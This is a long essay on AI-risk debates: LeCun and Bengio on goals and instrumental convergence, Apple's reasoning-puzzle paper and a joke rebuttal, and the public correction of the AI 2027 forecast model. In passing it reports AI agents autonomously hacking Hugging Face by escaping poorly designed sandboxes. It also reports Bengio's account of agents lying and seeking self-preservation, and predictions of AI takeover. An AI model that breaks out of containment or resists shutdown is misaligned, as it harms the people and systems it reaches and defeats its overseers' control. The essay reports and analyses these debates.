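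Turner later doubted that the theorems were very relevant to real AI, because they concern agents that pursue their reward as well as possible. In 2022 he argued that reward in training mostly strengthens whatever processes inside the network led to it, so the trained system may not be pursuing reward at all. He added a note to his review of the thread, saying that treating reward functions as goals was a misconception that could seriously damage people's understanding of AI. The next year he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, because it might mislead people into using optimal strategies to predict what trained systems will do.

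LeCun had made a similar point near the end of the thread. He told Russell that existing AI systems learn from an objective in advance and then carry out their task without regard to it. He argued from this that they couldn't spontaneously deviate from what they had learned, which is a stronger conclusion than Turner's. His observation was still a serious challenge to the coffee model, and nobody replied to it.

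### The mediator changes his mind

LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides in the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Bengio discussed his change of mind in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026. He said he had known the arguments for more than a decade. He had read Russell's book in 2019, and one of his students, David Krueger, had been very worried about AI. But he wanted to feel good about his work on making AI more capable, and he told himself that the danger was very far away. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer tell himself this when he thought about his children.

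He didn't mention the Facebook thread. He thinks people should keep answering their opponents' arguments one by one as a matter of honesty, but admits this is "not very effective".

In the interview, Wiblin began by recalling that in 2019 Bengio had called worries about loss of control "completely delusional and fantastical". Bengio said he hadn't used those words. Wiblin quickly withdrew them and suggested "ridiculous", perhaps only about the Terminator scenario, which Bengio thought was right. LeCun's complaint that Russell had called him stupid led to no such correction, although Russell kept commenting in the same thread.

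### AI without goals

In February 2026, both men attended the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that LeCun, who had left Meta and was now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, questioned there whether superintelligence was near. He also wrote a post attacking what Bengio had said at the summit. A blogger who asked a chatbot to comment on the post reproduced it in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

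According to LeCun, Bengio wanted AI systems to make predictions "without any goal", like idealised scientists, because goals would give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed completely because he thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that large language models are unsafe, but he thought this was because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training data. He wanted systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety guardrails.

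LeCun's paraphrase had some basis. In his 2023 essay *AI Scientists*, Bengio had proposed AIs that "do not act in the world and have no goals", modelled on an idealised scientist. A month before the summit, he made a narrower claim, telling Fortune (2026) that he was confident of building AI without "hidden goals, hidden agendas". In April he told Wiblin that his mathematical guarantee covers harm an AI causes because of implicit or uncontrolled goals, but not harm that bad people use it to cause.

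LeCun had also recently had a chance to hear the full proposal. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), he and Bengio gave consecutive talks in Montreal on 5 February and then sat on the same panel. Bengio described a predictor with no goals, which he called Scientist AI. Asked whether removing agency would limit what it could do, he answered that people could use the predictor as a building block for agents whose goals they control. LeCun's post left out this use of the predictor. Bengio later told Wiblin that the way he communicated the idea "could have been better" because he had concentrated on the predictor.

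Part of the quarrel was about the word "goal". Engineers train a weather model to make its forecasts as accurate as possible, so it has an objective in LeCun's sense. But it has no preference about whether it rains, so Bengio would say it has no goal. LeCun was right that a useful system needs some kind of objective, but that doesn't count against a predictor like this one, which has one.

Their proposed agents are also more alike than the argument suggests. In Bengio's design, a program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and to satisfy a safety goal. Suppose a robot is predicted to have a 99 percent chance of delivering coffee if it leaves its off switch alone, with almost no risk of harm. Disabling the switch would raise the chance of delivery to 100 percent but carry a 30 percent risk of harm. A program that rejects any action with more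 than a 1 percent risk of harm would leave the switch alone. In LeCun's design, the system uses a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions, then chooses among them using an objective that includes fixed safety constraints. He told the workshop that no prompt can get around these constraints, because they apply while the system is planning.

Bengio and LeCun still disagree about where the danger comes from. Bengio worries that training will give a system goals of its own, so he works mostly on keeping such goals out of the predictor. LeCun worries about systems that imitate people without any explicit objective. Both designs still need a definition of harm that covers the locked kitchen door as well as the button. In 2019, Russell doubted that anyone could write down such a definition in advance.

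### The same incidents, two explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so by that autumn LeCun and Bengio had real misbehaviour to argue about.

In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* used instrumental convergence to explain why AI systems might try to preserve themselves. Nobody gives a system the goal of survival, he wrote, but staying in operation and gaining control are "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". This is Russell's argument, but Bengio added that imitation may reinforce the same behaviour, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances. He also wrote that a system that has learned by trial and error keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming, even though training ends before people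 use it.

LeCun blamed the designers, as he had seven years earlier. Asked about the incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called them "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

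He may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the hack. But in 2019 he had argued that people clever enough to build superintelligent machines wouldn't be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. The agents of 2026 weren't superintelligent, so the hack doesn't refute that argument, but by his own account some of the world's best-funded engineers had built very capable systems and contained them badly. The phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" also fits Russell's coffee robot.

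## A critique and a joke rebuttal on arXiv: do reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles?

Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on what AI systems will soon be able to do. Researchers may have decades to work on alignment if current methods are about to hit a limit, but only a few years if they aren't. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple posted a preprint suggesting such a limit. Within days, a rebuttal appeared on arXiv with an AI model as its first author. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, had meant it as a joke, but many people shared it as a serious refutation. It contained mathematical errors as well as a sound objection to one of Apple's tests.

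### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. They chose puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, rather than the usual mathematics tests, because a model might have seen the answers to those tests in training.

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
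- Checker Jumping: make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: get *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange two stacks of blocks into a single stack in a given order.

Most of the experiments compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models with and without reasoning. Some also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

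On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but past a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that point, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for the solution didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

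For Checker Jumping, the finding about algorithms is less surprising than it sounds. The algorithm Apple supplied tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

### Did the models run out of room?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had failed because the answers were too long. The paper's first version assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves after each new move. At 10 tokens a move, a 1,000-move solution would then take about 5 million tokens, compared with 10,000 if the model listed each move once.

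| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Tokens to rewrite the list after every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.4 billion |

If the models had worked this way, they would have used up their 64,000 tokens at seven disks, almost exactly where Apple saw them start to fail. But readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models write the list only once. A single list fits within the limit for up to 12 disks, so the limit can't explain why models failed at eight.

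Lawsen posted a corrected version on 16 June, and also admitted that the first version had stated 5 tokens a move but used 10 in its formulas. According to a footnote, a reader of the draft had suggested the mistaken assumption, while the AI's own draft had assumed that the list grows in proportion to the number of moves. Lawsen kept the same conclusion, though the correction had removed its main support, and now argued that models stop early by choice because they misjudge how much room they have.

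There is some evidence for this. The rebuttal cites a tweet showing a model break off a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, the former CHAI student who had defended Hadfield-Menell's reading of CIRL, ran part of Apple's test himself and reported the results on LessWrong in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working them out. Chan thought this explained why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, and considered it good judgement.

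In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that models make their first wrong move early. With eight disks, it comes around move 40 of 255, when the model has written only about 400 tokens of its answer. This is a good reply to the claim that models ran out of tokens, but a weaker one to Chan, because a model that has stopped working out its moves will also go wrong early. However, Chan saw that behaviour only with nine or more disks, so it doesn't explain the failures at eight.

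A small, constant error rate could produce much of the collapse without any barrier. A model that gets each move right 99.7 percent of the time would solve about 68 percent of puzzles with seven disks, 46 percent with eight, 5 percent with ten and 0.2 percent with eleven. Apple's data don't quite fit this explanation either, because the first mistake should come at about the same move however many disks there are. Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

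### A boat with too few seats

Lawsen's best objection was about River Crossing. According to Apple's paper, the boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, but six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size. A model would have scored zero for correctly answering that those puzzles had no solution.

Apple may not have set the impossible version. A commenter on Chan's post, which made the same objection, pointed out that the paper's appendix specified a three-seat boat only for puzzles with up to five pairs, so the researchers may have used a bigger boat for the rest. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading, and that if it was right, the paper was badly written but the experiment was valid. Apple's later version of the paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs, on the grounds that a four-seat boat changes the problem too much. It doesn't clarify how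 many seats the boat had in the original tests.

Either way, the objection doesn't explain why the models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Chan found that they did much better when he used the puzzle's common names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". Sometimes the model gave the right answer even though its reasoning had never reached it, so it had probably memorised the answer. Chan called this the best case he could make for Apple's side.

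Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt called for the "minimum" sequence of moves. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, and Apple's program accepted any. The prompt printed in Apple's later version no longer includes the word "minimum". Apple answers critics in a section of that version but doesn't mention the change there.

### How the joke spread

Lawsen worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, and the first version of his paper listed "C. Opus, Anthropic" as lead author, meaning the model Claude Opus. He soon explained himself in a Substack post titled "When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral". The news site The Decoder quotes him calling the experience "kind of scary". Lawsen had expected readers to see the joke, but in a passage that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, he says a researcher told him that reviewers regularly see conference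 submissions of about this quality.

Chan independently reached a similar view of Apple's paper, which he found sloppy but no worse than the average machine-learning conference submission. He added in a footnote that the rebuttal was quite sloppy too. It put two of the puzzles in very hard classes of problem without a citation, and Chan thought at least one of these claims was false. The corrected version omitted both claims.

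Some readers took the byline to mean that Anthropic, which sells reasoning models, was answering Apple. RCR Wireless, in *Anthropic fires back*, attributed the paper to the company and later added a correction. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* presented the paper as a real contribution to the debate. A machine-learning journal club in Austin discussed it that November as the work of Anthropic researchers. Its organiser, Shin (2025), published a correction on 26 November, after a colleague at Anthropic told him about the joke. By then, Lawsen's explanation had been public for more than five months.

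The corrected version of the paper doesn't mention that the project began as a joke. Its argument is serious, apart from a few jokes in the notes, and its reference list still gives Apple's paper the arXiv number of a paper about DeepSeek-R1. Claude is no longer listed as an author. A note explains that Lawsen thought the model deserved to be first author but that arXiv doesn't allow AI models to be listed as authors.

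The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail on problems unlike those they trained on. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he compared the rebuttal to the Sokal hoax, in which a physicist got a nonsense article into a cultural studies journal. He called it "pathetic" that people were still sharing the rebuttal, and concluded that Apple was basically right. But the rebuttal's point that six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat is true regardless of who made it or why. Shin responded more carefully, apologising for not checking his source but keeping his own criticisms of Apple's experiments.

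### Fairer tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached, so it never had to write a long list. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still began to fail at around eight. This is the best evidence that Lawsen's explanation was at most partial. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks up and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

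They tried River Crossing only in versions that have a solution, and Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning, because two pairs can row over and one pair can bring the boat back, again and again, with every actor staying beside their own agent. That supports Apple's decision to leave such puzzles out. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work. Still, its success with 100 pairs shows that a model can follow a simple routine for nearly 200 steps, so a long answer isn't enough to cause a collapse.

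Other critics thought Apple had tested the wrong thing. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, accepted that accuracy drops sharply but blamed the test conditions, and called the result an "agentic gap". Chan asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots already have, such as code execution. Lawsen had asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. He didn't say how many trials he ran, and said he couldn't afford enough for reliable statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it.

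A third preprint, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" by Pro and Dantas, took a position between the two. According to the abstract, reprinted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), Lawsen had found serious flaws in Apple's experiments, but writing a program is a different skill from carrying out its steps. Pro and Dantas still thought models were unreliable at long step-by-step work.

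Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on tools by comparing the models to a student who complains about having to do integrals by hand because software can do them instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. In reply to a similar argument from Marcus, Chan said that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead. So the dispute depended largely on whether "reasoning" includes carrying out a long procedure unaided. Apple's paper used the phrase "generalizable reasoning" without defining it precisely enough to settle this.

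### What Twitter left out and arXiv left standing

The most widely read account of Apple's paper was probably a tweet by Ruben Hassid, who runs a company that generates LinkedIn posts. It said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all", and had 12 million views when Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. The tweet left out the medium-difficulty puzzles, on which reasoning helped, and the paper's warning that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Mowshowitz thought the research was fine within its limits but objected to how people were presenting it. Chan, who usually doesn't comment publicly on new papers, decided that a few tweets wouldn't be enough and wrote a response of about 4,000 words.

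On arXiv, both papers had a stable text that people could quote and check, which helps to show how the claims changed. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025) quotes a passage that describes accuracy as "collapsing to zero". Apple's later version changed this to "near-zero" and left out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks because of the worry about length. Apple's team therefore accepted several criticisms at least in part, but people who had seen only the tweet were unlikely to hear about it.

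Because arXiv has no comment section, the critics answered Apple with more preprints, and Apple's researchers replied to "some critics" in an appendix without naming them. Readers of Chan's post needed only a few comments to identify what was unclear about the boat, but they couldn't settle how many seats it had because nobody from Apple joined in. A comment section under the preprint might have let these readers discuss it with Apple's researchers, but only if the researchers had chosen to take part.

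The abstract, equations and references also made the joke look like research. arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the site, but they don't check its arithmetic as a referee might. Readers who took the joke's appearance on arXiv as a sign of quality were wrong to assume that someone had checked it.

### A stricter rule for opinion papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would only take review articles and position papers (which argue for a view) after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously decided at their discretion whether to take such papers. Authors now have to send proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. In a statement quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*,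 arXiv said that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers with no new results.

The rule might not have stopped Lawsen, since his paper reported a small experiment. But it could delay a critic who has found a mistake by reading carefully and has no new data. If moderators class the critique as a position paper, it has to wait for peer review, while the paper it criticises can go up as soon as they approve it. This gives AI safety researchers who write mainly conceptual arguments another reason to post them on the forums.

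### After the proofs of 2026

AI systems now solve problems far harder than any of Apple's puzzles. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. In a December 2026 LessWrong post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

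AI systems can also keep up careful work for much longer. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, from October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days. Proof-checking software rejects false steps, so the agents could find and fix their mistakes. The models in Apple's tests had no such help, and one wrong move ended the attempt.

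These achievements don't change what Apple measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fail at the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, and proving a theorem doesn't require writing out 1,023 moves from memory. But the suggestion that reasoning models were approaching a fundamental barrier was wrong, and it misled people who became less worried about AI because of it.

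## A forecasting model corrected in public: the AI 2027 timelines dispute

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. The group supported the story with a computer model that forecast when AI could do all of a leading AI company's programming. In June a blogger and computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the model's documentation. The group paid him $500, corrected several of the mistakes he found, and by January 2026 had moved its forecast dates later by two to four years. In November 2026 it moved them back to 2027 because of new evidence.

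The title misled many people about what the group expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explained that 2027 was the single most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event 50 percent likely, had already slipped to 2028, and other members had later medians. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and each of the next eight years 10 percent, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030.

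### How the model worked

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict in *Timelines Forecast* when a company would build a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast started from METR's measurements of time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested, had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

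Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland chose ten years, a little over 16 doublings. They thought the horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. They then adjusted the resulting date for the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast, for models that companies hadn't released yet, and for the help AI would give to AI research. A program repeated the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values, and the median arrival date was in 2027 for both forecasters.

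Lifland preferred a second model. It started with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to learn other skills, such as working in huge codebases without feedback. This gave medians of 2028 for him and 2027 for Jurkovic. After considering what the models left out, Lifland settled on 2030, Jurkovic on 2028, and a group of outside forecasters on 2033.

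### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic assigned a 40 to 45 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) focused on this curve.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 5.4 months, the third 4.86, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so every doubling finishes within five years of the start.

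| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if every doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 months of work | 39.1 | 60 |
| 20 | 130 years | 52.7 | 120 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 57.5 | 180 |
| 50 | 140 billion years | 59.7 | 300 |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as the model assumes, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a complex number with a negative real part.

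This doesn't make the model useless, as titotal acknowledged, because the program stops using the curve once the AI reaches the required horizon. The bigger problem is that the starting data have little effect on the forecast. If the AI in the table started at 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 36 extra doublings to reach 1.5 months of work, which would add 18 years on the steady curve but 20 months on the superexponential curve. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the group's code, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

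Lifland answered this in his notes on the model. He thought the arguments for the curve were stronger for long tasks, so anyone who starts the simulation at nanoseconds should also lower the probability of the curve. That is reasonable, but it means the forecast depends on the forecaster's judgement where a reader would expect it to depend on data.

METR had only 11 data points, too few to identify the right curve. When titotal fitted the superexponential curve and another accelerating curve to them, each with three parameters, the two fit almost equally well. Yet the first predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the second predicts a time horizon of a few months.

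The central disagreement was whether doubling the length of task an AI can do gets easier as tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that an AI able to do one-month tasks needs few new skills to do two-month tasks, whereas going from one day to two is harder. titotal doubted this even for people, because an amateur with good tutorials can manage a week's programming but a year-long project takes real expertise. AI systems also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. In the comments, he pointed out that with the original settings, the length of task an AI can do would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and asked what could change in that time to cause this. Lifland still found it intuitive that the step from 100 years to 1,000 would be easier than the step from one day to ten.

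### The text, the code and the graph

titotal also found three places where the group's public description didn't match its program. The documents and Lifland's reply largely bear him out.

He noticed that the "exponential" version of the model isn't exponential. In every version, AI speeds up AI research, so the horizon doubles faster and faster even when the forecaster has chosen a steady doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic had described this speed-up, but under a separate heading. They later added a note to the table of curves to make it clear.

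The second mismatch was in the RE-Bench model. The documentation shows a curve fitted to past scores, which predicts that AI will match the best people in 2026, but the code instead uses a range of dates that each forecaster chose. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then found the ranges in a table he had overlooked, apologised, and left a visible note in the article. He still thought readers would assume that the curve fed the simulation. The text under the table describes the fitted curve as slightly too fast, yet Jurkovic's range is mostly earlier than the curve's, which adds to the confusion.

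The most serious mismatch involved a graph in the story. Its caption gave the reduction per doubling as 15 percent, when the model used 10. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fit the line badly. Most importantly, the model hadn't produced the line. Lifland told titotal that it was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model. But Alexander had called a version of the line "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo had posted on Twitter that a new AI model's score was consistent with it. People on Twitter were therefore checking new results against a line that somebody had drawn by hand, or something close to it.

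### The reply

Lifland answered on LessWrong on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo.

| titotal's objection | Lifland's reply in June 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The graph didn't come from the model | Agreed and apologised | The group promised to fix this in future posts |
| One argument for the curve actually counts against it | Agreed | Lifland and Jurkovic removed the argument |
| RE-Bench adds nothing to the second model | Agreed that this was plausible | The next model relied on METR's horizons instead |
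| The superexponential curve is arbitrary | Called the exact choice "fairly arbitrary" but thought titotal's alternative less plausible | The group kept a superexponential trend |
| Too many numbers are guesses | Defended guessing as unavoidable | Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December |
| The speed-up from AI research help doesn't match the past | Hadn't examined this closely and probably wouldn't | Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug there in December |

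Lifland and Jurkovic removed their argument about release dates. They had written that AI companies used to hold finished models for months before release but now released them much sooner, and they took this as evidence for the superexponential curve. titotal showed that shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it is.

Lifland had the better case on one technical point. When titotal let a computer fit the RE-Bench curve freely, it levelled off at a score of about 0.5. METR's own reference solutions already scored 1.0, so Lifland thought that ceiling made no sense. But titotal had presented the fit mainly to show that the data couldn't determine a ceiling, and was right about that.

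The objection Lifland set aside turned out to be important. titotal had run the model backwards to 2022 and found it implied that AI progress had become about 66 percent faster since then, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent. titotal blamed the equation. A LessWrong commenter suggested fixing it by treating people's contribution as constant and letting only AI's contribution grow exponentially.

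In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that they had always meant the program to subtract people's own contribution to research speed before interpolating, then add it back. Both the symptom of the error and the fix had been on LessWrong since June. Suppose AI research now runs at 1.1 times its normal speed and will run at 8.5 times once a superhuman coder exists. People's own contribution is 1, so the program should have interpolated between 0.1 and 7.5 and added the 1 back, which gives a speed of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder. The program skipped the subtraction and got 3.06. This error put the superhuman coder's arrival about nine months too early.

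Commenters also argued about what kind of evidence the model provided. One said he had always given weight to the forecasters' intuitions, but would have been disappointed if he had believed the graphs were simple extrapolations. Another saw the model as a check that the group's larger view didn't contradict known trends. Lifland admitted that he had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because it might lead people outside the community to dismiss the forecast. In December he added one stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

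In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. He also thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That concern is fair, since the model forecasts something that has never happened, but it doesn't excuse a graph that the model didn't produce.

### How far the dates moved

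Lifland had started changing the model before titotal's critique appeared. In May he made several changes, which he credited to suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The changes moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest one accounted for software improvements getting harder to find. Lifland had put the new version online without announcing it. He apologised for this to titotal, who had written most of his critique about the old version.

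Lifland first wrote that titotal's points wouldn't significantly move the group's overall median, then crossed this out and wrote that they plausibly would. In July he moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, from 2031 to 2033. He cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

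| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's programmers | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all of its researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model at the end of 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The group attributed about two years of a five-year difference to expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding. It attributed roughly one year each to new estimates of the required horizon and its growth, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the cost of running experiments. The group wrote that better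 modelling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

The new model kept a superexponential trend, which the group now justified mainly by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. In April the group had mentioned this argument but hadn't fully endorsed it. The choice of trend still mattered a great deal, since switching to a steady exponential delayed Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034.

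titotal did better on this point over time. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that predicting coding automation from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They were unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they acknowledged that disagreement over the superexponential trend leads to vastly different dates. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

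By then the forecast dates were already moving earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI would replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress, where it could be measured, was at about 65 percent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They later revised that figure to 75 percent.

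The largest change in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Five simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028.

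Their own model had failed to predict this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. If METR is right, the biggest correction of December 2025, which reduced how much AI would help with research in the near term, moved the forecast further from the truth. Fixing the bug was still right, but the bug may have been cancelling out another error. Lifland and colleagues couldn't yet explain what had gone wrong. They began the post by warning that it might contain errors and asking readers to report them.

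Mowshowitz (2026) collected other people's reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including a whole section for sceptics. But he also reported that Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff in 2021, now thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Why the corrections happened

Because the code was public, titotal and the Reddit user could test the model without anyone's permission. The code was only about 300 lines long, so a physicist could read all of it in his spare time and establish that the RE-Bench curve wasn't in it. The forecast was also a number, so people could say how much a mistake mattered, such as nine months, which was much more useful than calling the forecast "somewhat overconfident".

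Publishing the code wasn't enough by itself to expose the model's problems. The post *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had also run the simulation and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero. The author admits to missing just how odd the curve was, along with many of the other problems. titotal found them by spending far longer on the model, and he needed a dozen graphs and a venue with no length limit to explain them. But the critique was so long that Lifland didn't get around to examining the part closest to the bug.

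The forecasters' behaviour probably mattered most. Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors, ran new simulations to test the graph, and agreed to several changes before the critique appeared. The group already paid people who found mistakes. Apple's researchers faced equally specific objections the same month, but they answered their critics in an appendix without naming them. They could have joined the discussion on LessWrong as easily as Lifland did.

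### What news readers learned

The group reported that almost a million people had visited its website within a few weeks, and a YouTube video about the story got millions of views. titotal had planned to wait for the predictions to fail, and wrote his critique only because the story kept spreading. The model's documentation now includes dated notes about the bug and the judgement involved, but most people who know the story from a video have no reason to read them.

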